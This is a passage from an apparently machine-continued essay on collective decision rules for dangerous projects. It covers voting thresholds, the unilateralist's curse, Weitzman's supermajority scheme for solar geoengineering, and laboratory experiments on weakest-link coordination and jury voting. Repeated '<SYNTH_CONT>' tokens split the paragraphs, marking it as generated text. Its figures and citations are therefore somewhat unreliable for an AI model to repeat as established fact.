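The condition is easier to meet when the hazard would kill everyone. Even communities with very different ways of life nearly all want to survive, so each has reason to treat the others' restraint as a warning. They may still disagree about how much risk a benefit is worth, and a community in desperate need may accept more risk than a comfortable one.

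Communities that can talk can share their views directly instead of inferring them from silence. Duggan and Martinelli cite Coughlan's result that a single straw vote is enough for jurors to share everything they know, if they have the same aims and each signal is either favourable or unfavourable. If the 15 scientists held such a vote and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Communities with conflicting aims would have a reason to misreport what they had found.

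## Decision rules that reduce the risk, and what they cost

Communities that agree on a decision rule in advance do not have to interpret one another's silence. Each states its opinion, and the rule combines the opinions into one decision for all. Their choice of rule determines which mistakes they are likely to make.

### Five actors under different rules

As before, there are five actors whose errors are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Each approves a project if its own estimate is above zero. The table shows how often each rule leads to approval of a harmful project worth −1 and to rejection of a good project worth +1.

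| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two of five must approve | 18% | 0.3% |
| One designated actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority (three of five) | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.3% | 18% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 58% |
| All five act on their average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

One formula gives all the rows that count approvals. If each of *N* actors approves with probability *p*, and the project needs at least *k* approvals, it goes ahead with probability

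Σ C(*N*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *N*,

where C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* actors out of *N*. For the harmful project *p* is 0.159. Exactly three actors approve it 2.8% of the time, exactly four 0.27% and all five 0.01%, which makes 3.1% under majority rule.

Each extra approval required makes false approvals rarer and false rejections more common. Voting still does better than letting one actor decide. Requiring four of five actors to approve blocks good projects about as often as a single actor would, but lets through less than a fiftieth as many harmful ones. Averaging the actors' estimates does better than a majority vote because it takes into account how strongly each actor leans. But one actor with a wild or dishonest estimate can swing an average, while in a vote that actor counts only once.

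*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses the same approach to compare organisations whose members share a goal but can each pass on only a yes or a no. In a polyarchy, a project that one unit rejects can go to another, and a single approval is enough. In a hierarchy, a project moves up level by level and fails at the first rejection. In a committee, everyone examines every project, and *k* members must approve it. Communities without any common rule form a polyarchy.

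The three also differ in how many evaluations they require. With five members and the same error rates, a hierarchy discards the harmful project after 1.2 evaluations on average, whereas a polyarchy spends 3.6 on it. For the good project, the hierarchy averages 3.6 and the polyarchy 1.2. A committee always needs five, though its members can work at the same time, while a hierarchy may take a long time to approve anything. Sah and Stiglitz find that polyarchies do relatively better as the proportion of good projects rises or as bad ones do less damage. Requiring only one approval may therefore suit ordinary inventions, whose failures usually do little damage, but be a poor rule for releasing something into the atmosphere.

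### Condorcet's theorem and its limits

The low error rate of majority voting is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At 40%, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

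Independence among voters is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot is not enough, because voters who never influence one another may still have read the same reports and learned the same methods.

Suppose the evidence that voters share is clear nine times in ten, and each voter is then right 84% of the time. In the tenth case it is misleading, and each voter is right only 16% of the time. Overall, a single voter is right 77% of the time and a majority vote among five is right 88% of the time, but adding more voters can't raise this above 90%. Raising the approval threshold does little to help a very large electorate. When the evidence is misleading, about 84% of voters will approve a harmful project, which is enough to pass a three-quarters rule. A threshold above 84% would block such projects, but also nearly every good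 one. Separate investigations would reduce the danger more than requiring more votes based on the same report.

### How the best threshold depends on the stakes

Majority rule is best for the five actors only if the two errors are about equally bad. Suppose that good and harmful projects are equally common, and that each actor approves a good project 84% of the time and a harmful one 16% of the time. Each yes then multiplies the odds that the project is good by 0.841/0.159, or 5.3, and each no divides them by 5.3. The odds are 5.3 to 1 after a vote of three to two, 5.3³ (149) to 1 after four to one, and 5.3⁵ (about 4,200) to 1 after five to zero.

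The group should go ahead if these odds exceed *L*, the loss from a false approval divided by the loss from a false rejection. Three approvals are enough if *L* is below 5.3. Four are necessary if *L* is between 5.3 and 149, and all five if it is between 149 and 4,200. If a false approval is 10,000 times as bad as a false rejection, even unanimous approval by these five does not justify going ahead.

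In general, if each of *N* voters is right with probability *a*, the number of approvals must be at least

*k* = *N*/2 + ln *L* / (2 ln(*a*/(1 − *a*))).

If harmful projects are more common than good ones, *L* must also be multiplied by the odds that a project is harmful. *Are qualified majority rules special?* similarly derives the best special majority from the initial bias towards the status quo, the voters' ability and group size.

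Because of the logarithm, the requirement rises slowly with the stakes. When a false approval is a million times worse than a false rejection, voters who are right 84% of the time need 15 approvals out of 20, or 55 out of 100. The margin is ten in both cases, because the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. Sah and Stiglitz find more generally that when members are equally prone to both kinds of error, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows or its members become more skilled. Less reliable voters need a larger margin. If each is right only 60% of the time, the same million-to-one ratio requires 68 approvals out of 100, and even a unanimous vote of 20 would not be enough.

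A margin of ten votes is such strong evidence only when the votes are independent. If all the voters rely on one report that is right nine times in ten, and read it perfectly, their unanimous approval gives odds of only 9 to 1 that they are right. Using the 55-vote rule would then be reckless if the project could cause a catastrophe. Without independent evidence, the communities would do better to forbid the project, even if all of them favoured it.

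### Decisions that cannot be undone

A community can reconsider a rejected project next year but cannot undo an irreversible release. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models a similar asymmetry, in which a large electorate votes repeatedly on whether to remain in a union or leave it for good. In each period, leaving is worth 1 to some people and 0 to the others, while remaining is worth 0.5 to everyone. The share who would gain by leaving changes unpredictably between periods.

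If leaving were reversible, the electorate should leave whenever more than half would gain. If it is permanent, remaining has an extra value because it keeps the choice open. Suppose the share of gainers is equally likely to be anywhere between none and all, and that people value each period δ times as much as the one before. The share that would justify leaving is then

*s* = (1 − √(1 − δ))/δ,

which is 76% when δ is 0.9 and 91% when δ is 0.99. The more people care about the future, the larger the majority they should require for a permanent step.

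Simple majority can fail badly in this model. Even when it would be best never to leave, voters who expect the others to leave soon anyway see little point in waiting, so they vote for whatever suits them now, and the electorate soon leaves. A high enough threshold prevents this. Moldovanu and Rosar also find that setting the threshold too low can be much worse than setting it too high.

They acknowledge that supermajority rules let a minority impose the status quo on everyone else, which is especially harmful if change is likely to become more desirable. As an alternative, they examine a two-sided rule, under which either option becomes permanent if it wins by a large enough margin, and a narrow result leads to another vote. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) also conclude that an irreversible decision calls for a supermajority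 when voters learn more about their preferences over time. But they find that a supermajority rule can make individual voters less cautious, and that a project may even pass early when it would have failed under simple majority.

Repeated votes add to the risk, because a permanent project needs to pass only once. Suppose the supporters of a harmful project can bring it back every year, and the five actors reassess it from scratch each time. The chance that it has passed reaches one half after 22 votes under majority rule, and after about 250 if four approvals are required. Limiting how often a proposal may return would also help.

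These arguments assume that waiting is safe. Weitzman imagines a world in which melting ice or methane releases could cause lasting damage before countries cut their emissions enough. Delay can then cause irreversible harm too, which weakens the case for a high threshold or even favors a low one.

### When the voters want different things

In the calculations for the five actors, the project has the same value for everyone, and each vote is evidence about that value. Weitzman also derives a supermajority rule, but he uses the free-driver model, in which countries know what they want and vote according to their interests. They disagree because cooling affects them differently.

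Each citizen of country *i* prefers a level of cooling *x*ᵢ. If the actual level is *y*, the citizen's loss is

- λ(*y* − *x*ᵢ) if there is too much cooling, and
- (1 − λ)(*x*ᵢ − *y*) if there is too little.

The weight λ is the same for everyone, and is above one half if too much cooling is worse than too little. The best level minimizes the sum of everyone's losses.

To find it, let *G*(*y*) be the share of the world's people who want no more than *y*. If the level rises slightly, each of them loses λ per degree and each of the others gains 1 − λ, so the average loss changes at the rate

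λ*G*(*y*) − (1 − λ)(1 − *G*(*y*)) = *G*(*y*) − (1 − λ).

Cooling should therefore increase while *G*(*y*) is below 1 − λ, that is, while more than a share λ of the people want more. A voting rule can apply this test by requiring a share λ of the votes to raise the level and a share 1 − λ to lower it. Weitzman proves that a level is socially best exactly when it is an equilibrium of this rule, meaning that no proposal to change it can win more than the required share of the votes. If λ is one half, the rule selects the median voter's preferred level. If λ is ¾, the weight Weitzman suggests, raising the level takes three quarters of the votes and lowering it takes one quarter.

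Suppose again that five equally populous nations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5°C of cooling. Four of them (80%) favour moving from 0 to 0.2, so that proposal passes. Only three (60%) favour going on to 0.4, so that proposal fails. One nation (20%) wants to return to 0, which is not enough to lower the level. The table compares this result with those of other rules.

| Rule | Cooling | Total loss |
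|---|---|---|
| Any nation may act | 1.5°C | 3.6 |
| A nation chosen by lot decides | 0 to 1.5°C | 1.36 on average |
| Simple majority | 0.4°C | 0.78 |
| Three quarters to raise, one quarter to lower | 0.2°C | 0.63 |
| Unanimity to raise, any one nation may lower | 0°C | 0.68 |

Every rule in the table does much better than leaving the decision to the dominant free driver. Simple majority does slightly worse here than no cooling, because it gives too little weight to the harm from too much cooling. If the climate worsens and countries want more cooling, they can vote for it without renegotiating the voting rule.

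The result depends on everyone having the same losses per degree, which Weitzman calls a very strong assumption. If the hottest nation suffers ten times as much as the others from each degree of cooling it lacks, the best level is 0.6°C, but the vote still settles at 0.2°C. The outcome depends on how many people want more cooling, regardless of how badly they need it, so a country facing floods would have good reason to object.

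Weitzman thinks an agreement on cooling may be slightly easier to reach than one on cutting emissions, because cooling is so cheap that countries would not first have to argue about who pays. Ideally, they would choose λ before they know whether they will want more cooling or less. But Weitzman admits he has no good answer to why a country would give up its freedom to act.

### The price of a veto

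Requiring unanimity creates the spoiler case, in which one member can block a good project, even though it may seem the safest rule for a dangerous release. More than half of the good projects in the first table fail under this rule, although no member in the model is selfish. A selfish member can do more harm by withholding consent until the others pay.

A veto does protect communities that fear being sacrificed for the general good. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) recounts a classic argument that only unanimity ensures that a joint action benefits every member. Among the five nations that want different amounts of cooling, the one that wants none could veto any cooling under unanimity, but it has to accept 0.2°C under the three-quarters rule.

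A unanimity rule lets one cautious community prevent an aerosol release only if releases are forbidden until every member approves. If releases are allowed until every member agrees to a ban, the same rule lets one eager community block the ban. Sovereign states that have signed no treaty start in the second situation, so a minimal framework that required unanimity for any new restriction would leave them exposed to a release by the most optimistic member.

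### Rules that need little communication

A vote takes time and organisation, and its subject may be too dangerous to discuss widely. Bostrom and colleagues therefore consider norms that actors can follow without meeting. Under one norm, the tallest person able to undertake the initiative decides alone, and everybody else holds back. Among nations, the one whose name comes first in the alphabet could decide. Height is unrelated to good judgement, but the norm removes the excess action that results when several people each decide separately. In their simulation with five actors, it does almost as well as the more complicated method where each actor raises its own threshold for acting.

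Letting the tallest actor decide is simple, but in the table for five actors, a single decider makes each type of error 16% of the time, compared with 3% for a majority, and nobody corrects the decider's biases. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people would accept such a norm. The rule also requires each actor to know whether a taller one exists. If two communities are unaware of each other and both believe the decision is theirs, the chance of a false approval rises to 29%.

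Under another norm, each actor goes ahead only if it thinks most of those able to act would vote in favour. If everyone predicts the others' opinions correctly, the result is the same as an actual vote's. Bostrom and colleagues expect the norm to help somewhat even when actors predict poorly, provided that the most enthusiastic ones realise they are unusually optimistic.

A community needs some outside knowledge of the others' views, such as their past decisions, before it can use the norm to restrain itself. Suppose it knows only its own estimate and thinks good and bad projects are equally common. If its estimate is positive, its best guess is that the true value is positive too, and therefore that most of the others will also approve. It then goes ahead just as a naive actor would.

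### Who votes, and with what weight

Those able to act are often easy to identify, which is an advantage of holding a vote among them, but the result can be badly skewed. In the earlier case of twenty nations, only the three or so that overestimated a harmful project built the aircraft for it. Those three would approve the project unanimously, even though a vote of all twenty would reject it by seventeen to three. Bostrom and colleagues also object on moral grounds that two of three capable actors may favour a project even when almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it.

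Including everyone in a decision can make a group less likely to find the right answer. Suppose one community is right 84% of the time, and two others that are each right 55% of the time join it with equal votes. A majority of the three is right only 72% of the time. But competence is hard to measure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that people ruled by others without a vote are owed a reason, established to a high standard.

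Unequal weights offer a compromise. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, prove that the best rule for people with the same goal is a weighted vote. If a member judges good and bad projects correctly with the same probability *a*, its weight should be proportional to ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). A community that is right 90% of the time should therefore have about 5.4 times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time. With these weights, members can vote for what they judge best, without the strategic reasoning that troubles juries. Agreeing on the weights would be difficult, since few communities will accept that their judgement is the worst.

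When interests conflict, votes should not be weighted by competence. Weitzman suggests weighting them by population, so that each person's losses count equally. Whether people or communities are counted can decide the outcome. If the nation that wants 1.5°C of cooling contains 80% of the world's people, it gets the full 1.5°C under a three-quarters majority by population. If each nation has one vote, four small nations keep the level at 0.2°C against the wishes of most of the world's people.

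Equal votes for communities also reward division. If the nation that wants 1.5°C splits into thirteen communities, they hold thirteen of the seventeen votes, just over three quarters, and can raise the level to 1.5°C on their own. The other four nations have less than a quarter of the votes, too few to lower it. A framework that lets people form new communities freely would encourage this. The split would also distort a vote meant to pool information, since the thirteen would probably rely on the same scientists and add little evidence. Weighting votes by population removes the incentive to divide, but it leaves small communities with almost no say over hazards that could destroy them.

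### Members who will not be bound

All these rules depend on every actor obeying the result. If one of the five acts whenever its own estimate is positive, while the other four follow the majority, the chance that the harmful project goes ahead rises from 3% to 17%. It is 29% if two actors ignore the vote and 40% if three do. A stricter rule hardly helps, because a single actor that follows its own judgement wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time even if the rest require unanimity. If that actor wants the project for its own benefit, it is certain to go ahead.

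Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether four nations that intend to abide by a vote should let a fifth take part if it is determined to proceed whatever the result. It seems unfair for the fifth to influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and excluding it might encourage nations to commit to abiding by the vote. But exclusion is a mild penalty, because a nation that can act alone does not need a vote to approve its own project and loses only its say over what the others do.

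Maggi and Morelli examine when countries will keep to a vote without outside enforcement. They model joint actions that work only if every member takes part. In their two-country example, an action brings each country a benefit of 1 and costs each either 0.5 or 1.2. If one country has the low cost and the other the high cost, acting gives them a combined gain of 0.3, so both would agree beforehand to act in such cases. But the high-cost country then loses 0.2 by keeping its word.

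Suppose the two costs are equally likely and independent, and that one breach ends all cooperation. Cooperation is then worth an average of 0.2 per period to each country. The high-cost country will comply if it values each period at least half as much as the one before, because its expected future gains are then at least as large as its present loss. If countries care less about the future than this, the best self-enforcing rule is unanimity, which never requires a member to act against its own interest. Maggi and Morelli offer this as a reason why NATO and the World Trade Organization decide by unanimity.

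Their model predicts that majority rule is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences, decide together often and can compensate one another. If members are moderately patient, they can sustain it on low-stakes issues but not on high-stakes ones. A minimal framework does poorly on nearly all of these conditions, because its members are free to differ and decide few things together, and those few things are matters of survival. A member that breaks the rule also has less future cooperation to lose than it would in a closer union.

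Unanimity is not self-enforcing when one actor can act alone. In Maggi and Morelli's model, a country that votes no can make the action fail by staying out, but it cannot stop another country from releasing aerosols this way. Unless the most willing country cares enough about future cooperation or a penalty to hold back, its approval alone is enough to decide for everyone, whatever the treaty specifies.

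Weitzman's proposal includes an executive body that can penalise countries for ignoring a vote and a court to settle disputes, though he concedes that there are very few precedents for binding international votes. The penalties would also have to work against the strongest members. If Horton, Smith and Keith are right that only the United States and China could carry out a large aerosol programme over strong opposition, the other members would find it hardest to punish the two countries most able to defy the vote.

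## Laboratory experiments on weakest links, lone actors and votes

Economists and political scientists have tested parts of this theory by paying people, usually students, to play small versions of the games. They have studied weakest-link games the most. There is less evidence on lone actors, and some of it comes from experiments about juries.

### Weakest links in pairs and in large groups

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules. Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules when subjects contributed one after another, but only partly approached the theoretical ideal when subjects chose at the same time by sealed bid. This fits Varian's argument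 that visible early moves overcome mistrust, though communities that cannot inspect one another's laboratories are closer to the sealed-bid case.

The best-known experiment on simultaneous choice is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Seven groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University, roughly a hundred people in all, played without talking. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and then learned the lowest effort in the group. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoff in dollars as

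0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

An extra unit of the shared minimum is worth twice what it costs, as on the island of Anarchia. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, a player in a pair should therefore choose 7 if the partner is at least 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, a player should choose 7 only if each of the other 14 is at least 95% likely to do so.

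None of the seven large groups reached the better outcome. Efforts varied widely at first, but from the fourth round on the minimum was 1 in every group, and by the tenth round 72% of the players were choosing 1. When some of the same students later played in pairs, 12 of the 14 pairs that stayed together reached an effort of 7. The players evidently understood the game and wanted the better outcome, but did not trust 14 other people to choose it.

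Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several experiments with versions of this game. The table shows the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

| Players | Number of groups | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 2 to 6 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
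| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The lower rows contain few groups, but the pattern is very clear and starts with groups of three. Hirshleifer expected the best equilibrium to prevail, and it did in most pairs but in none of the groups of six or more. The result is also worse than Varian's model of identical agents suggests. These players all faced the same payoffs, so mistrust alone was enough to keep the large groups from the best equilibrium.

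Weber explains the slide with a model of how players adjust. Player *i*'s choice in round *t*, before rounding to a whole number, is

*a*ᵢₜ = (1 − β)*x*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β*y*ₜ₋₁ + ε ᵢₜ,

where *x* is the player's own last choice, *y* is the last minimum, β says how strongly the minimum pulls, and ε is a random error that reflects uncertainty about the others. Suppose that everybody chose 5 in the last round and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest new choice will be about 4.4 on average in a pair but about 3.3 in a group of 15. That lower minimum then pulls everyone's next choice down, and another error takes the group lower still. The errors shrink as players gain experience, so a pair may settle before it has fallen far.

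### What restores coordination

Van Huyck and his colleagues also ran a version in which effort was free. In the first round 84% of the players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. If each member of a group of 15 independently has an 84% chance of choosing 7, all of them do so only 7% of the time. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% of the players were choosing 1 within five rounds. The period of high effort had not created a lasting habit, which suggests that a subsidy for safety would have to continue for as long as the hazard does.

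Myung and Romero, in *Designing Experiments with Computational Testbeds*, confirmed in the laboratory that when the cost of effort is higher, the minimum effort in a group is lower and groups settle more quickly. Weber mentions a few studies in which better incentives helped groups of seven or eight. So payoffs matter even when, in theory, every common level of effort is an equilibrium both before and after the payoffs change.

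Weber's own remedy was to start with a small group and add players gradually. Each session had twelve students, who played a game with the same structure. Each player earned $0.90 a round if all chose 7 and $0.30 if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 lost $0.30. In five control sessions, with 60 students, all twelve played from the beginning. In the other sessions, only two students played for the first several rounds, and the rest joined on a schedule that everyone knew. These sessions lasted 22 rounds. In some of them, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. In others, they had waited in another room and knew nothing of the group's past.

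The minimum never settled above 1 in the control groups or in the groups whose newcomers were uninformed. It did in several groups with informed newcomers, and some of those settled on 7 with all twelve members, but other groups with informed newcomers still failed. Growth helped only when the newcomers knew the record and the existing members knew that they knew it. For autonomous communities, the nearest equivalent would be a small club with strict safety rules and a public record of compliance, which admits others slowly. However, communities waiting to join such a club can still cause the harm, whereas the students waiting to join a group in Weber's experiment could not lower the minimum.

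Letting people choose their own groups can also help, but it has the same limitation. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge, in a game where larger groups could earn more. Large groups with high effort came to dominate most of the experimental communities. Small "seed" groups seemed to set a norm of maximum effort, and their members did not panic when effort briefly dipped. Players who doubted the norm at first eventually followed it. This is encouraging for joint projects with a membership, such as a shared laboratory, but leaving careless partners offers little protection when their accidents reach everyone.

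In another laboratory experiment, groups of fixed size coordinated best at high stakes when the stakes had risen gradually. Communities might similarly practise on minor shared risks before they rely on one another for major ones.

Weber reports that talking helps small groups coordinate, but that large groups still find coordination difficult. How much talking helps seems to depend on whether the group has a clear target to discuss.

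### When nobody knows how much care is enough

An experiment at the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics varied the threshold that groups had to reach to avoid a loss. The 580 students played in groups of ten, and each had 20 tokens. Contributions brought a small return to every member, and each member lost €15 if the group fell short of the threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to contribute at least the threshold amount, which was either 15 tokens or an unknown number from 10 to 20, all equally likely. Under the sum rule, the group's total had to reach either 150 tokens or an unknown number from 100 to 200.

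Each group played only one round. The students first chose without communicating or learning the result. They then joined new groups and announced what they would contribute and what they thought the group should contribute, before choosing again. The pledges were not binding. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known threshold | 30% | 90% |
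| Weakest link, unknown threshold | 2% | 15% |
| Sum, known threshold | 30% | 60% |
| Sum, unknown threshold | 37% | 50% |

Groups of ten did very well when they knew the threshold and could talk, better than any other large weakest-link groups in the experiments described here. Everyone could see that 15 was the right number, and 77% of the students contributed exactly what they had pledged. But the average chance of success with messages fell to 46% when the threshold was uncertain, even if the students knew it was 14, 15 or 16.

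Standard theory does not predict this. When the threshold is unknown, every common contribution from 10 to 20 tokens is an equilibrium under the weakest-link rule, and everyone does best at 20. Under the sum rule, the only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing. The effect of uncertainty under the sum rule was too small to distinguish from chance, although these equilibria suggest it should do more damage there. Earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg had found the expected damage under the sum rule, with success falling from 80% to 7%. Their subjects contributed only about half of what they pledged, while the Vienna students mostly kept their word. Barrett and Dannenberg's subjects had also played practice rounds, in which they may have learned not to trust pledges.

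Average contributions under the weakest-link rule were about the same whether or not the students knew the threshold. The difference came from a few people. With an unknown threshold, 5% of the students contributed nothing. If such people are scattered at random among groups of ten, the chance that a group contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

and four of the ten groups did in fact include somebody whose contribution was too low for any possible threshold. This is the same arithmetic as for accidents. Under the sum rule, generous members can make up for a few people like this, but under the weakest-link rule they cannot.

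Real hazards usually have unknown thresholds. For example, nobody can be sure how much containment a new pathogen requires. Communities could still agree on a definite standard, like the standard of due care that Varian recommends. The experiment suggests that a clear number makes coordination easier, but it did not include an agreed standard that might turn out to be too low.

### Whoever wants most sets the level

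All the players so far wanted the same outcome. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's free-driver problem, in which they do not. The 144 students, at the University of Bologna, decided in teams of two after a minute or two of online discussion. The instructions spoke only of "production" and never mentioned the climate. In each round a team received 150 units of experimental money, worth €0.75, and chose how much to produce, from 0 to 15. If the team produced *g* and all the teams together produced *G*, it earned

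150 − 4*g* − 10 × |*G* − *G*\*|,

where *G*\* was the total that this team preferred. The teams first played in pairs and then, for 15 rounds, in groups of six. In every group of six, two teams preferred a total of 2, two preferred 6, and two preferred 10.

A team that prefers a total of 10 gains 10 from each extra unit and pays only 4, so it should keep producing until the total reaches 10. The others cannot stop it, even though combined earnings are highest at a total of 6. In the experiment the average total was 9.8, and the teams that preferred 10 produced 86% of the units. Combined earnings were 82% of the maximum, slightly below the 87% that theory predicts. The most eager teams earned 115 per round and the least eager 70. Free driving was therefore about as strong as predicted, and the eager teams showed little restraint for the sake of the others.

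The pairs behaved the same way, with the total close to what the keener team wanted. But the experiment does not show how free driving worsens as the number of actors grows, because the experimenters fixed the highest preference at 10 in every group of six. If preferences were drawn at random, a larger group would tend to include a more extreme preference.

#### Undoing what others do

In half of the sessions, teams could also produce negative amounts, down to −15, and so undo one another's work. In theory, this brings the total down to 6 but also leads to a wasteful struggle, in which the teams that want 10 produce as much as they can and the teams that want 2 remove as much as they can. Combined earnings were predicted to be 67% of the maximum but were only 34%.

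The average total was 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but totals varied widely. Groups hit 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. The total was zero or less in about 23% of rounds and 15 or more in about 16%. These misses cost 44% of the maximum earnings, and the struggle between teams cost 22%. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that teams avoided extreme choices to prevent escalation, and that this moderation made them unpredictable. Even the teams that wanted 6 earned only 67 per round, compared with 109 when nobody could undo anything.

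Misses were far less costly in pairs, at 8% of the maximum, so having more actors made matters worse here. The swings shrank with experience but never disappeared. A technology for reversing a harmful act may therefore be a poor safeguard if every community can use it at will. In a real climate, overshooting one year might also do damage that the next year's correction could not repair.

#### Paying the eager to hold back

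Side payments could help in principle. When the total is 10 and the two eager teams share the work equally, each of them earns 130. If they produced only 6 between them, each would earn 98, so they would need 32 each, or 64 together, to make up the loss. The other four teams would gain 40 each, or 160 together, so they could pay the 64 and still be 96 better off.

No single team would pay the whole amount, however, because it costs 64 and brings that team only 40. At least two teams must contribute, and each would prefer that the others pay. Paying only one of the eager teams would achieve nothing, since the other would have reason to bring the total back to 10 and could do so alone. Abatayo and colleagues also ran sessions with treaties and with transfers, but kept those results for a separate paper.

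The gifts from rich to poor players in Lei and colleagues' experiment are only weak evidence that paying for restraint would work. A poor player already wants to be safe, whereas a free driver has to give up something it wants and may ask for more money later.

### Voting under a unanimity rule

The Bologna teams knew exactly what they would gain or lose, so none of them acted on a mistaken estimate. Jury experiments are closer to the unilateralist's curse, because when conviction requires a unanimous vote, one juror can block it, just as one scientist can publish alone.

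*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six under majority and unanimity rules, with and without deliberation. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence was against it. This roughly matches Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. For example, if each juror's evidence is right 70% of the time, then by their formula a juror with evidence of innocence should vote to convict 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of six.

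People also seem able to reason this way when nobody tells them the odds. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015), subjects voted strategically even though they did not know how reliable their evidence was. This matters because no community will know exactly how reliable its own or anyone else's judgement is. However, *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof than earlier work, reports that strategic voting occurs but is generally weaker than predicted.

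Incomplete adjustment may help innocent defendants, because jurors who adjust too little acquit too readily. In the experiment with groups of three and six, unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, although Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts the opposite. In the scientists' version of the game, acquitting corresponds to publishing, so the same behaviour would lead to too many harmful publications.

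The effect can be large. With six scientists whose signals are again right 70% of the time, at least one publishes something harmful 88% of the time if they are all naive, and 48% of the time if they are fully strategic. If those with favourable signals publish at a rate halfway between the naive and strategic rates, the figure is 74%, so going halfway to the right amount of caution removes only about a third of the excess risk.

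#### The missing experiment

No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have tested the unilateralist's curse directly. The jury game has the same mathematics, but its subjects know that they are voting and how many others will vote. Someone who has found a dangerous technique may not think of the decision as a vote. Subjects overbid in the auction experiments that Thaler describes, which suggests that lone actors may allow for the curse less well than jurors do.

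A direct test would be simple to run. It would give each member of a group a private, imperfect signal about whether a project would raise or lower everybody's earnings, and let any one member launch it. With signals that are right 70% of the time, groups of three naive players would launch a harmful project 66% of the time, and groups of six would do so 88% of the time. Groups of strategic players would launch it about half the time at either size. Experimenters could also hide the number of players, or let the group vote first and see whether the outvoted members respected the result. Without such a test, we don't know how far ordinary people fall short of the strategic ideal when they can act alone, or whether Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity would change what they do.

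### How far the results apply to real catastrophes

The stakes in these games were small. A student in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in about two hours, and those in Bologna took home about €20 on average. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they would also increase the loss from being the only careful one. Fear of that loss was the main reason groups did badly in the weakest-link games.

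Unlike the students in these experiments, governments have expert staff and can threaten, trade and inspect. Abatayo and colleagues used teams partly because teams tend to decide more rationally than individuals, but a team of two students is still very different from a ministry. The students in most of these games were also alike in wealth and in what they stood to lose. Where communities differ in these ways, a common target such as 15 tokens may suit some much better than others.

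The groups were small too. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* used a game modelled on a bank run, in which leaving money in the bank pays only if enough others do the same. When leaving it in was risky enough, the behaviour of groups of ten did not predict that of larger groups. The Vienna students' 90% success rate might therefore not hold in a world of a hundred communities.

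Most of the experiments had many rounds, and a single bad round cost little. In van Huyck and colleagues' game, the best and worst possible payoffs in a round were only $1.20 apart. Players could see what had gone wrong and try again, and nothing they did in one round damaged the next. A catastrophe may allow only one round, in which case first choices are the most relevant evidence, and they were mixed. In the large weakest-link groups, first choices were higher than later ones, since the players had not yet learned to distrust one another. But when the Bologna teams could undo one another's production, the early rounds were the most erratic.

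Repetition also made Weber's remedy possible. The experimenter wrote the group's lowest effort on a board after every round, so newcomers could see that nobody had shirked. Communities that handle dangerous pathogens have no comparable record of the lowest effort among them. A year without an accident may mean that every laboratory was careful or that a careless one was lucky, and only inspections can show which.

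## Historical cases of joint restraint and of acting alone

Campaigns to eradicate smallpox and polio offer a good test of the weakest-link theory, because the disease keeps infecting people wherever a campaign has failed, which leaves a record of the lowest effort. Clear historical tests of the unilateralist's curse are harder to find, since an honest mistake can look much like a difference of interests.

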